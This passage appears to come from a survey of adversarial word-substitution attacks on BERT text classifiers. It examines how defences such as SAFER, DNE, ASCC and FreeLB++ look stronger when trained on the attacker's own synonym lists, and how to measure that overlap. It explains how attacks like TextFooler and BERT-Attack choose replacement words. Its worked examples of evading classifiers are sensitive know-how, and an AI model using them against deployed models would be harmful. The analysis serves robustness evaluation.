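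Attacks called TextBugger can use different word sources. TextAttack's documentation table lists only character edits for TextBugger, but the source code also imports a component, based on the counter-fitting paper, that swaps words for their neighbours in a set of vectors. Formento and colleagues report that the original TextBugger used GloVe, whereas the toolkit's version uses counter-fitted vectors. They ran the original algorithm with GloVe, so their TextBugger results involve a different word source from those of a study that ran the toolkit's recipe. The toolkit's use of counter-fitted vectors probably explains why *Model-tuning Via Prompts* describes TextBugger as an attack that uses them.

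The count also depends on the version of the table. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* has a shorter table of 19 recipes, without A2T, LEAP or the three non-English recipes. It lists counter-fitted vectors for six of them, or seven if TextBugger is counted.

Toolkit defaults can also differ from the published attack. BERT-Attack originally took 48 candidates per word, but TextAttack now uses 8 to keep the running time manageable. TextAttack's current version may therefore be much weaker than the one in the paper, given how much the number of candidates changed the TextFooler results above. A2T takes its words from counter-fitted vectors unless the user sets an option to use a masked language model instead. A custom attack built from TextAttack's embedding-swap component uses 15 candidates per word by default, compared with TextFooler's 50.

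TextAttack also includes augmenters, one of which uses WordNet and another of which uses counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A developer who trains with the second and tests with TextFooler has run a matched attack, perhaps unintentionally. The two word lists still differ, because TextAttack's version of TextFooler allows words with a similarity as low as 0.5. Hauser and colleagues found that attacks tend to use low-similarity words, so the words missing from the training data may be the ones the attack uses most.

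A paper may also report different synonym sources for different experiments. In the initial runs to tune the limits on attacks, *Searching for an Effective Defender*, by Li, Xu and colleagues, states that every attack used GloVe neighbours except BERT-Attack and the character-level DeepWordBug. That would include PWWS, which normally uses WordNet. For the main experiments, the paper states that the attackers' synonyms came from counter-fitted vectors. Both statements may be correct, but a reader who found only the first would conclude that the attackers and defenders used the same vectors.

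### A filter that changes the attack

The augmentation experiment of Hauser and colleagues shows how an audit can change the interpretation of a result. They fine-tuned BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, then attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. They set the cut-off on counter-fitted cosine to 0.5 for the augmentation described earlier. TextFooler already used the same cut-off, and Hauser and colleagues added it to PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE as an extra filter.

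| Part of the experiment | What proposes the words | What filters them |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | Counter-fitted cosine of 0.5; sentence similarity |
| PWWS, as tested | WordNet | Counter-fitted cosine of 0.5 |
| BERT-Attack, as tested | 48 predictions from BERT | Counter-fitted cosine of 0.5; weak sentence similarity |
| Augmentation | All counter-fitted neighbours above 0.5 | The combined stop-word lists of the four attacks |

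Counter-fitted vectors appear in every row. Hauser and colleagues also use them as the source of words for a further step at test time. The next table gives attack success rates in per cent. TextFooler has the same figure in the first two columns because it needed no new filter.

| Collection and attack | Original attack, no defence | With the cosine filter, no defence | With the cosine filter, augmentation |
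|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 84.99 | 84.99 | 52.37 |
| AG News, PWWS | 64.95 | 16.38 | 10.73 |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 79.43 | 20.72 | 18.61 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 90.47 | 90.47 | 29.79 |
| Yelp, PWWS | 92.23 | 33.26 | 10.52 |
| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 93.47 | 49.53 | 16.49 |

On AG News, the filter alone cut PWWS's success rate by 48.6 percentage points, and augmentation then cut it by another 5.7. Someone who compared the original attack's success rate with the rate after both changes would credit the defence with a drop of 54 points, but nine-tenths of that drop came from restricting the attacker. The filter also cut BAE's success rate from 14.27 to 0.32 per cent on AG News and from 31.50 to 0.41 per cent on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues did not test BAE with augmentation.

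They attribute the drop to how few words pass all the tests at once. A replacement in BAE must be among BERT's predictions, have a counter-fitted cosine above 0.5 and keep the sentence similarity very high. PWWS has the same problem to a lesser degree, because many WordNet synonyms are not close neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors. TextFooler is unaffected because it draws its candidates from the same vectors that the filter uses.

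The filter is defensible as a rule about which words an attacker may fairly use. Hauser and colleagues argue that their defence only makes sense if the attack uses the same cut-off as the defence or a stricter one. They also found that people rated most of the attacks' replacements as changing the meaning, and concluded that a masked language model's top suggestions need a check on word similarity.

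The augmentation can draw on every word above the cut-off, and the filter removes every attacking word below it, so all the remaining candidates for an augmented word are in the defender's set, whether WordNet or BERT proposed them. Coverage is 100 per cent by construction, except possibly for stop words and words without vectors. The PWWS and BERT-Attack results are therefore further matched tests. A held-out test would have run the augmented model against PWWS with all its WordNet synonyms, the version that succeeded on 64.95 per cent of AG News texts.

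On Yelp, augmentation removed about two-thirds of each attack's successes. On AG News, it removed 38 per cent of TextFooler's successes, 34 per cent of PWWS's and only 10 per cent of BERT-Attack's. The low figure for BERT-Attack is further evidence that training on the attacker's words doesn't guarantee a strong defence. Some of the improvement may have come from longer training, since the augmented models trained for 12 epochs (full passes through the data) and the undefended ones for 2.

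How a developer samples from a source also matters. Hauser and colleagues also retrained BERT on stored examples from TextFooler attacks, more than 103,000 for AG News and 179,000 for Yelp. The examples came from the same counter-fitted vectors as the augmentation. On AG News the two methods did about equally well, with TextFooler succeeding 56.20 per cent of the time against the retrained model. On Yelp it succeeded 95.12 per cent of the time against the retrained model, slightly more than against a model with no defence. Against the model trained with augmentation, it succeeded 29.79 per cent of the time. They suggest that Yelp reviews were so easy to attack that the stored examples were too mild to teach the model much. The attack had changed only one or two words in 26 per cent of the Yelp examples, compared with 11 per cent on AG News.

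A third method generated new adversarial examples during training. With this method, TextFooler's success rate on AG News was 34.54 per cent, lower than with either of the other two. But it took 160 hours, compared with about five and a half for augmentation. On Yelp, TextFooler succeeded 59.52 per cent of the time, though that model had not finished training.

### Two ways to count shared words

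Once the evaluator has both word lists, there are two common ways to compare them. With $A$ and $D$ again standing for the attacker's and the defender's candidates, the Jaccard index divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either set:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap D|}{|A \cup D|}$$

Coverage, defined earlier as $|A \cap D| / |A|$, is the share of the attacker's words that the defender also has. It may differ greatly from the share of the defender's words that the attacker has, whereas the Jaccard index is the same in both directions.

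In the earlier "recommend" example, coverage was one third. The two sides share one of four words, so $J$ is 25 per cent. Coverage in the opposite direction is one half, because the attacker has one of the defender's two words.

Now suppose the defender trains with 30 words for "recommend", including all three of the attacker's. Coverage rises to 100 per cent, since the attacker has nothing new to try. But $J$ falls to 3 out of 30, or 10 per cent, because the defender has so many words that the attacker doesn't use. A low Jaccard index can therefore hide a completely matched attack. **For judging inflation, coverage of the attacker's words is the better measure.**

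When the two sets are the same size, one measure determines the other. If each has $n$ words and they share $k$, then $J = k/(2n - k)$ and coverage is $C = k/n$, which gives

$$C = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

### The published overlaps

Formento and colleagues compared four word sources in pairs. For each pair, they calculated the Jaccard index for every word that both sources contain and averaged the results. They also compared the sources' vocabularies, meaning all the words in each source. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to the per-word averages.

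| Pair of sources | Average Jaccard | Highest for any one word | Shared vocabulary, as a share of the smaller source | Coverage if the sets were equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted and WordNet | 1.6% | 23.4% | 47.5% | 3% |
| WordNet and masked model | 2.0% | 11.3% | 47.5% | 4% |
| WordNet and GloVe | 2.4% | 22.0% | 37.8% | 5% |
| Counter-fitted and masked model | 3.6% | 38.0% | 68.8% | 7% |
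| Masked model and GloVe | 9.0% | 81.8% | 75.0% | 17% |
| Counter-fitted and GloVe | 10.4% | 73.0% | 95.8% | 19% |

Almost every word in the counter-fitted vectors also appears in GloVe, but the two sources usually suggest different replacements for it. Both sources can contain "contrived" and "engineered" without both offering "engineered" as a replacement for "contrived". An evaluator who reported the 95.8 per cent overlap in vocabulary as overlap in replacements would greatly exaggerate the match.

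Only 31,233 of WordNet's 147,306 entries (21.2 per cent) have a counter-fitted vector. Many of the rest are probably too rare to matter in an attack, but a filter that accepts words without vectors could still behave quite differently from one that rejects them.

The low averages are hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets, which the appendix with these figures does not give. For example, if WordNet offered 5 synonyms for a word and the counter-fitted vectors offered 50 neighbours, $J$ would be only 10 per cent even with all 5 synonyms among the neighbours. With these set sizes, a $J$ of 1.6 per cent would mean that the neighbours included about 17 per cent of WordNet's words, compared with about 3 per cent if the sets were equal in size. So training a defence with counter-fitted neighbours could cover more of PWWS's words than one would expect from the Jaccard figure. For masked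 language models, an average also depends on the sentences used. It is safest to measure overlap on the texts that the attack will use.

Li, Xu and colleagues give a much higher figure for the defenders' GloVe synonyms and the attackers' counter-fitted ones. About 70 per cent of the words in the defenders' set also appeared in the attackers' vocabulary. For those words, the attackers' set contained 73 per cent of the defenders' synonyms. (The 73.0 per cent in the table above is a coincidence. It is the highest Jaccard index that Formento and colleagues found for any single word.)

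Set size is one possible reason for the gap between 73 and 19 per cent. If both sets were the same size, an overlap of 73 per cent would mean a Jaccard index of 57 per cent, far above the average of 10.4 per cent that Formento and colleagues found. To get 73 per cent coverage from a Jaccard index of 10.4 per cent, the attacker's list would have to be almost seven times as long as the defender's. Averages over many words don't follow these formulas exactly, but with a gap this large, the two studies must have built their sets differently. For instance, a short list of close GloVe neighbours would overlap much more with the counter-fitted neighbours than a long list that includes loosely related words. Differences in vocabulary could also contribute to the gap. GloVe has 400,000 words and the counter-fitted vectors have 65,713, so many GloVe neighbours could never appear in the counter-fitted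 lists unless the developer first removed words missing from the counter-fitted vocabulary.

The 73 per cent is the share of the defenders' words that the attackers also have, which is the reverse of coverage as defined above. The defender would have practised on only about 11 per cent of the attacker's words if the attacker's list were seven times as long, but 73 per cent if the lists were equally long. The published figure is compatible with both, so it doesn't establish how well prepared the defenders were. It does show that GloVe was a less independent choice than it might seem. Counter-fitted vectors can start from GloVe, as Formento and colleagues explain, so the defenders and attackers were using closely related sources.

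### Weighting by the substitutions that succeed

An average over the whole vocabulary gives every candidate the same weight, but an attack uses only a few of them. Suppose an attacker has ten candidates for "contrived" and the defender has trained on eight of them, so coverage is 80 per cent. If 70 of 100 successful attacks on this word use one of the other two candidates, the defender has trained on the substitutions used in only 30 per cent of those attacks.

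Attacks tend to use unusual replacement words. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the training data. For TextFooler on AG News, the median original word occurred 736 times and the median replacement 18 times. For PWWS on Yelp, the medians were 5,715 and 13. BERT-Attack was an exception, with a median of 3,398 for its replacements on Yelp. The replacements also tended to be more typical of another class. On AG News, 67 per cent of the words that TextFooler replaced were relatively most frequent in the text's true class, compared with 25 per cent of their replacements. A candidate list could therefore match the attacker's well for common words but miss many of the rare or misleading ones.

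It is therefore better to weight coverage by the substitutions in successful attacks:

1. Run the attack on the undefended model and keep the $M$ texts on which it succeeds.
2. For each text $j$, list the set $P_j$ of all pairs $(w, v)$ in which the attack replaced the word $w$ with $v$.
3. Find the share of these pairs for which $v$ is in the defender's set $D(w)$, and average it over the texts.

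$$C_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{|\{(w,v) \in P_j : v \in D(w)\}|}{|P_j|}$$

Averaging over texts keeps one long review with 15 replacements from counting as much as 15 short reviews with one replacement each. When augmentation draws words at random, $D(w)$ should contain only the words that appeared in the training data at least once, since words that were available but never drawn had no effect on training.

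The evaluator should repeat the calculation with the attacks that succeed against the defended model. A defence changes which substitutions work, so the first calculation can't show how the attacker would respond. Suppose weighted coverage is 90 per cent before the defence and 20 per cent after it. The attacks that still succeed then rely mostly on words the defender left out, which points to a gap in the word list. If coverage stays at 90 per cent, the model is failing on words it was trained on, and a longer list is unlikely to help much.

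### A parallel from image recognition

Image recognition researchers have faced a similar problem. They often train classifiers on altered images, then test them on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with different alterations, such as added noise and blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked whether the training alterations worked because they resembled the test corruptions.

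Images have no word lists to compare, so they needed a measure of distance. They represent each alteration, such as a particular amount of blur, by how far it shifts a trained network's internal features on average over many images. Their "minimal sample distance" is the distance from the average position of a corruption to the nearest of many sampled training alterations:

$$d = \min_{a \in S} \left\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_c \right\rVert$$

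Here $S$ is the sample of training alterations, $f(a)$ is the average shift that alteration $a$ causes, and $\bar{f}_c$ is the average shift for the corruption. Adding unrelated alterations to training doesn't increase this distance, just as adding unrelated words to the defender's list doesn't reduce coverage.

Mintun and colleagues found that smaller distances were associated with lower error on the corruption. Several well-known augmentation methods did markedly worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. This suggests that a good score can come partly from similarity between training and test, even when nobody has copied the test corruptions.

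Their measure also accounts for near misses, whereas coverage counts "artificial" as entirely new to a model trained on "engineered". An evaluator could measure the distance from each of the attacker's words to the closest word in the defender's set, ideally with vectors that neither side used. Averaging these distances works for images but would be less suitable here, because a word-substitution attack searches for the most harmful replacement. It would be more informative to report how many of the attacker's words lie far from anything in the training data, and how often those words appear in successful attacks.

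## Comparing a defence with and without the attacker's synonym set

Counting shared words shows only how much a defence could have gained from the attacker's list. To measure the actual gain directly, an evaluator can train the same defence twice, once with the attacker's synonyms and once with synonyms from another source, and run the same attack against both models. Li, Xu and colleagues did this in 2021 as part of their TextDefender benchmark.

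### The TextDefender experiment

The benchmark covers eleven defences, ten of them from earlier work, all built on BERT and trained on AG News or IMDB. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered text over the whole test set and accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen texts. The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, and all of them had to keep within four limits:

- The altered text needs a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
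- The attack may consider at most 50 replacements for a word.
- It may change at most 30 per cent of the words on AG News and 10 per cent on IMDB. At the average text lengths, that is about 13 words and 21 words.
- It may query the model at most 50 times for each word in the text.

The benchmark uses 50 replacements because longer lists hardly lowered the accuracy of undefended BERT any further. Its limits on the attacker favour the defender, but they are necessary because few models withstand an attacker who can change every word and make unlimited queries.

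In their main comparison, Li and colleagues ran TextFooler and TextBugger with synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, and gave any defence that needed synonyms a set from plain GloVe vectors. They then retrained three of these defences, SAFER, DNE and ASCC, with the attackers' synonym set.

### How the three defences use synonyms

In SAFER, Ye and colleagues replace words at random during both training and testing, so changing the synonym list affects both stages.

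DNE (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble) mixes word vectors instead of swapping words. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, replace the vector of each word with a weighted average of its own vector and those of its synonyms:

$$\nu(w) = \sum_j \beta_j \mathbf{v}_j, \qquad \beta_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \beta_j = 1$$

If the list is "contrived", "engineered" and "artificial", one draw might weight their vectors 70, 20 and 10 per cent respectively. All such averages together form the convex hull of the vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them. The weights are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose settings determine whether a typical draw lies near a single word or near the middle.

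Because DNE samples again at test time, training also includes synonyms of synonyms, at less than half the weight. If an attacker has already changed "contrived" to "engineered", DNE samples around "engineered", and some of those points lie outside the region around "contrived". During training, a gradient search looks for points in the enlarged region that raise the model's error, and the model trains on every point the search visits.

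ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination) uses the same kind of region. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, don't draw the weights at random but search for the ones that do most harm, and subtract a penalty from the search objective:

$$H(\beta) = -\sum_j \beta_j \log \beta_j$$

This entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when all words have equal weight. The penalty therefore favours single words over blends, which no attacker could type. In one ablation, accuracy under PWWS was 75.7 per cent with the penalty and 61.6 per cent without it.

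According to Li and colleagues, all three defences were originally tested with access to the attacker's synonyms. Zhou and colleagues took DNE's synonym lists from the genetic attack. ASCC reached 79.0 per cent accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack with a recurrent network. In TextDefender, using BERT and synonyms from GloVe, its accuracy on IMDB was 19.4 per cent under TextFooler. The model, the attack and the synonyms all differ, so the gap of about 60 points can't be attributed to the synonyms alone.

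### How much of the gain disappeared

The table shows accuracy under attack on AG News in per cent and gains in percentage points. Undefended BERT had an accuracy of 19.1 per cent under TextFooler and 23.5 per cent under TextBugger. The last column is the share of the gain that disappears when the defender no longer has the attacker's synonym set.

| Attack and defence | Accuracy with the set | Accuracy without | Gain with the set | Gain without | Share of gain lost |
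|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 27.5 | 12.7 | 54% |
| TextFooler, DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 9.6 | 63% |
| TextFooler, ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 19.9 | 9.1 | 54% |
| TextBugger, SAFER | 55.4 | 41.2 | 31.9 | 17.7 | 45% |
| TextBugger, DNE | 42.2 | 28.2 | 18.7 | 4.7 | 75% |
| TextBugger, ASCC | 44.2 | 37.0 | 20.7 | 13.5 | 35% |

Every defence loses between a third and three quarters of its gain. All three lose fewer points under TextBugger than under TextFooler, as expected, because TextBugger also misspells words and a synonym list helps little against misspellings. But the two attacks share a word source, so the lower half of the table does not independently confirm the upper half.

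The percentages are less stable than the percentage-point figures. In another table, Li and colleagues give 27.2 per cent for undefended BERT under TextBugger. This is probably a copying slip, since their main results give the same figure for BERT-Attack. With that baseline, DNE's loss under TextBugger would be 93 per cent instead of 75.

DNE's figures with the shared set are also slightly inconsistent. An accuracy under TextFooler of 44.9 per cent and a success rate of 54.0 per cent imply that the model classified 97.6 per cent of the sample correctly before the attack, compared with 93.4 per cent of the full test set. If recalculated from the success rate and the 93.4 per cent, DNE's loss would be about 60 per cent, so the conclusion still holds.

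Sharing the set slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered text, by 0.5 points for SAFER and DNE and 0.9 for ASCC, so it did not make the models better classifiers in general. Li and colleagues attribute DNE's poor results, both on unaltered text and under attack, mainly to the mismatch between the synonym sets, but their ablation supports this only for accuracy under attack.

These percentages may not hold for other datasets. Li and colleagues report no runs with the shared set on IMDB, but without it SAFER gained 29.2 points on IMDB under TextFooler, more than it gained on AG News with the attacker's full list.

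### What else changed with the list

The GloVe lists and the counter-fitted lists overlapped heavily, as the previous section explained, so a defence without the attacker's set had still been trained on some of its words. A truly separate list would probably have reduced the defences' robustness more.

But the GloVe lists may also be worse, since they can include antonyms and, as Li and colleagues point out, other words that are not synonyms. A defence that trains on poor replacements could do badly against every attack, including those that don't use counter-fitted vectors. Some of the lost gain may therefore come from the quality of the lists rather than from the mismatch with the attacker's synonym set.

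How much harm antonyms in the synonym list do depends on the task. In film reviews, a model that learns to keep its label when "worst" becomes "better" has learned something false. In AG News, the task is to classify news items by topic, and "shares rise" and "shares fall" are both business news, so antonyms should do much less damage. List quality is therefore a weaker explanation for these results than it would be for IMDB.

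Counter-fitted lists also contain odd words, but a matched defence can benefit even from those. For example, the lists in Chiang and Lee include "toys" as a replacement for "sets". Training on this pair teaches a model little about English, but it helps against an attacker who will try the same substitution.

### Separating the match from the quality of the list

An evaluator can separate these effects by using two word sources, P and Q, for both defence and attack. One model trains with P and another with Q, and each faces an attack with P and an attack with Q. Let $G_{da}$ be the robustness gain when the defence uses source $d$ and the attack uses source $a$. As a simple model, suppose that

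$$G_{da} = q_d + h_a + m \cdot \mathbf{1}[d = a]$$

where $q_d$ is the contribution of the defender's list whatever the attack, $h_a$ depends only on the attack, and $m$ is the bonus for a match. TextDefender compared two defences under the attack with P:

$$G_{PP} - G_{QP} = (q_P - q_Q) + m$$

This difference mixes list quality with the match. Under an attack with Q, the bonus goes to the other defence:

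$$G_{PQ} - G_{QQ} = (q_P - q_Q) - m$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the quality of the lists and leaves the interaction:

$$I = G_{PP} - G_{QP} - G_{PQ} + G_{QQ} = 2m$$

Half the sum of the two differences gives $q_P - q_Q$. The invented gains below, in percentage points, show why the extra runs matter.

| Cause of the drop | Defence P, attack P | Defence Q, attack P | Defence P, attack Q | Defence Q, attack Q | Match bonus $m$ | Quality difference |
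|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match only | 27 | 12 | 12 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| Quality only | 27 | 12 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Both | 27 | 12 | 18 | 23 | 10 | 5 |

The three cases have the same values in the two columns for attack P, the only columns that TextDefender's ablation covers. Someone who saw just those columns would report a loss of 15 points in every case, even though none of that loss comes from shared vocabulary in the second case.

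The design takes little work. The undefended accuracy for each attack cancels out of $I$, so an evaluator can calculate the interaction from four accuracies under attack. Li and colleagues had already trained both versions of SAFER, DNE and ASCC, and had used attacks with GloVe neighbours when they set the limits. They could have completed the design by running those attacks against the six models.

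GloVe is an awkward source for the attack because its neighbour lists include antonyms. WordNet and counter-fitted vectors would be a better pair, and their lists overlap less. The two attacks should use the same search, filters and number of candidates. If P contains most of Q's words but Q contains few of P's, the bonus will differ between the two directions, and $I/2$ is only their average. $I/2$ also measures the advantage of a full match over a partial one, so it is too small when the sources overlap. The simple model breaks down near the limits of the scale. For example, if an attack is so weak that both defended models withstand nearly all of it, their results will show almost no difference, whatever lists they use.

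### Withholding part of one list

Withholding a random part of a single synonym source during training keeps synonym quality roughly constant. In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give each word up to eight counter-fitted neighbours, train with a random fraction $\gamma$ of them and test with them all. They round up, so a word with eight neighbours keeps one at $\gamma = 0.1$ and four at $\gamma = 0.5$. The withheld words come from the same list as the others and should be about as good on average.

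They compare interval bound propagation, the certified training described earlier, with a method that changes the word vectors. For each coordinate, this method finds the largest gap between a word and any of its synonyms. It shrinks the sum of these gaps while keeping randomly chosen other words at a distance. This makes the box around each word's synonyms smaller, which tightens the bounds on the model's output. With the full lists on IMDB, certified accuracy was 76.7 per cent for interval training, 72.4 for the new vectors with ordinary training and 84.8 for the two together.

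As $\gamma$ fell, the certified accuracy of interval training dropped quickly, while the new vectors with ordinary training held fairly steady. Combining the new vectors with interval training worked best in most cases. So two methods can score similarly on a fully shared list but depend on it to very different degrees.

Training may still have exposed the defence to some of the withheld synonym pairs. Wang and colleagues select synonyms for each word separately, so "movie" may be missing from the list for "film" while "film" is still on the list for "movie". A method that pulls the two words' vectors together needs the pair in only one list. If all neighbour relations were mutual, training on half of each list would still expose the method to about three quarters of the pairs, since $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Withholding each pair in both directions would be better. Even then, all the test words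 would come from the source used in training, so the test can't measure how well the defence works against an attacker who uses another dictionary or a language model.

### Defences without a word list

SAFER, DNE and ASCC all scored well only with the attacker's list, which might suggest that nothing else works. Li and colleagues found a counterexample in FreeLB, a method that shifts word vectors during training and never selects replacement words. It adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the vectors and increases the model's error step by step:

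$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the disturbance back if it grows beyond $\epsilon$. Earlier work set $\epsilon$ very low, at about 0.01, to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Li and colleagues removed the limit, so only the number of steps restricts the size of the disturbance, and named the result FreeLB++. Removing the limit raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 30.5 to 45.8 per cent. In the main comparison, with 30 steps, FreeLB++ reached 51.5 per cent, more than SAFER did with the attacker's full list. Its accuracy on unaltered text was 95.1 per cent, slightly above that of undefended BERT.

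The next table shows gains on AG News in percentage points. SAFER, DNE and ASCC appear without the attackers' set.

| Defence | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 12.7 | 17.7 | 12.1 |
| DNE | 9.6 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| ASCC | 9.1 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 19.5 | 19.8 | 15.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 32.4 | 32.4 | 14.6 |

FreeLB++ gains more than twice as much against the two attacks that use counter-fitted vectors as against BERT-Attack. Shared vocabulary can't be the reason, because FreeLB++ has no word list. If an evaluator trained a model on counter-fitted neighbours and saw the same drop under BERT-Attack, they could easily attribute all of it to words missing from the augmentation data. Running a defence without a word list through the same attacks gives some idea of how large a drop to expect even without shared vocabulary. The pattern doesn't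 hold on IMDB, where FreeLB++ gained 35.0, 37.6 and 34.1 points against the three attacks.

A defence can also become fitted to an attack without sharing its words. Li and colleagues measured accuracy under their three attacks at different numbers of steps, and accuracy for FreeLB++ peaked at 30, the number they used on AG News. They tuned on separate development texts, but the reported gains may still be somewhat higher than they would be against an attack not used in tuning.

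Adversarial data augmentation, which trains on examples from a real attack, is harder to compare with the other defences because it may have used the attackers' synonym set. It beat SAFER, DNE and ASCC on AG News under all three attacks when those defences lacked that set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation requires knowing a specific attack in advance, and they do not name the attack that generated the training examples. Their rule of separate synonym sets should in principle apply to augmentation too, but they do not confirm that the generating attack used GloVe.

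The scores don't establish whether the training examples came from counter-fitted vectors. On IMDB, augmentation gained 8.7 points under TextFooler, 10.8 under TextBugger and only 1.6 under BERT-Attack, which would be consistent with that source, but on AG News the three gains are much closer. The configuration in the released code may show which source was used. If the examples came from TextFooler with counter-fitted vectors, augmentation's 38.6 per cent is fairly compared with SAFER's 46.6 per cent and is no longer impressive.

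### Later evaluations without the attacker's synonyms

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) call a defence "synonym-aware" if it knows some or all of the attacker's substitutions during training, and "synonym-unaware" otherwise. They cite the experiments of Li and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues as reasons to prefer the unaware setting. Their own method, FAT, perturbs word vectors as FreeLB++ does, but takes a single gradient step per text.

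They found that single-step and multi-step perturbations agreed in direction on more than 90 per cent of dimensions, so the extra steps add little. The direction also changes slowly between passes through the data, so FAT starts each perturbation in the direction of the previous one. FAT needs two gradient calculations per text in each pass, while the five-step method in their comparison needs six, so FAT can complete 30 passes in the time the other method takes for 10.

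The table gives percentage accuracy under attack for undefended BERT and FAT, on 800 texts per collection. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Collection | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5 → 70.8 | 20.3 → 55.1 | 48.7 → 75.0 |
| AG News | 20.5 → 62.3 | 6.5 → 48.0 | 42.7 → 63.6 |
| QNLI | 5.3 → 48.3 | 3.5 → 33.0 | 10.9 → 44.3 |

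On AG News, FAT gains 41.8 points under TextFooler and 41.5 under BERT-Attack, so its gain is almost the same when the attacker's words come from a language model. This is weaker evidence of wider robustness than it would be if all the figures came from one experiment. Yang and colleagues copied the undefended results, and those of the rival defences, from a 2022 paper on the Flooding-X method, so differences in the toolkit version or the sample of texts could account for part of the gains.

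They also chose a disturbance size of 0.2, the value that gave the highest accuracy under TextFooler. This is less of a concern because they report that even the worst setting between 0.1 and 1.0 beat every competing defence under that attack.

Another of their tests doesn't rely on copied results, as far as the paper indicates. It uses GBDA, an attack that follows the model's gradients. FAT raised accuracy under this attack from 0.4 to 46.8 per cent on IMDB and from 0.4 to 26.5 per cent on AG News. On QNLI it reached 42.3 per cent, behind the 47.8 per cent of Flooding-X, another defence that uses no synonyms.

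*S-GBT* (2026), a certified defence, still defines robustness over fixed lists of nearest neighbours, as Bouri and Saoud do. Comparing such a defence with and without the attacker's synonyms requires no change to the proof. The evaluator trains and certifies with one list, then runs the same attack twice, once using only that list and once using candidates from another source.

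## Training on one word source and attacking with the others

A comparison of two word sources can mislead if one of them is unusual. With four or more sources, an evaluator can train a separate model on each, attack every model with every source, and check whether each model is most robust to attacks from the source it was trained on.

### The train-by-test matrix

The results form a grid. Each row is a model trained with one word source, each column is an attack that uses one word source, and each cell gives accuracy under attack. The diagonal cells show matched attacks, where the model and the attack use the same source. An extra row shows an undefended model. As in the two-source design, everything except the word source should stay the same, including the amount of altered training text.

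Attacks differ in strength, so the fair comparison is within a column. Let $A_{da}$ be the accuracy of the model trained with source $d$ under an attack with source $a$. With $k$ sources, the matched advantage in column $a$ is

$$\Delta_a = A_{aa} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{d \ne a} A_{da}$$

A single column can still be misleading, because a poor model from one training source lowers the matched advantage in its own column and raises it in all the others. Averaging $\Delta_a$ over all the columns removes this effect, since each row supplies one matched cell and $k-1$ unmatched ones. Under the simple model in the previous section, the average equals the match bonus $m$.

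The undefended row is needed to tell whether the defences work at all, but not to calculate the matched advantage. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) trained five Bangla sentiment models on paraphrases, on back-translations (from Bangla to English and back), or on examples from all its attacks. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the five models and four datasets.

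| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

In the first two rows and columns, matching lowers the success rate by only half a point on average, which suggests that the choice of training attack made little difference. Ahmed and colleagues also conclude that training on one attack protects against others, but every model in the table had some adversarial training. They say they are still evaluating the undefended models under the same protocol. Elsewhere in the paper, the paraphrase attack fools an undefended BanglaBERT on about 13 per cent of texts, while the average for their hardened BanglaBERT models is 16.3 per cent. The two tests used different data and possibly different settings, so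 the comparison doesn't show whether the training helped or did harm.

### New attacks with old words

Each column should stand for a word source, not an attack. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) introduces an attack that uses LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to choose which words to replace. The attack takes its replacements from WordNet, as PWWS does. In a matrix that already has a PWWS column, it would add a new way of choosing which words to replace but no new words to replace them with.

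An attack's name can also be misleading about its word source. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes an attack called "Synonym Swap" that hides words, takes BERT's 20 most likely predictions for each gap, and keeps those with the right part of speech. The name suggests a dictionary, but the attack belongs in the same column as other attacks that use BERT.

### How SemRoDe aligns clean and attacked texts

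Formento and colleagues built a four-source matrix to test SemRoDe, a method based on an observation about how BERT represents altered text. BERT converts each review into a list of 768 numbers, which its final layer uses to assign a label. When they plotted these lists, the original film reviews formed two clusters, one positive and one negative, and the altered reviews formed two more. The final layer had learned from the original clusters and often misclassified texts that fell outside them.

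SemRoDe tries to bring the altered texts back to where the originals lie:

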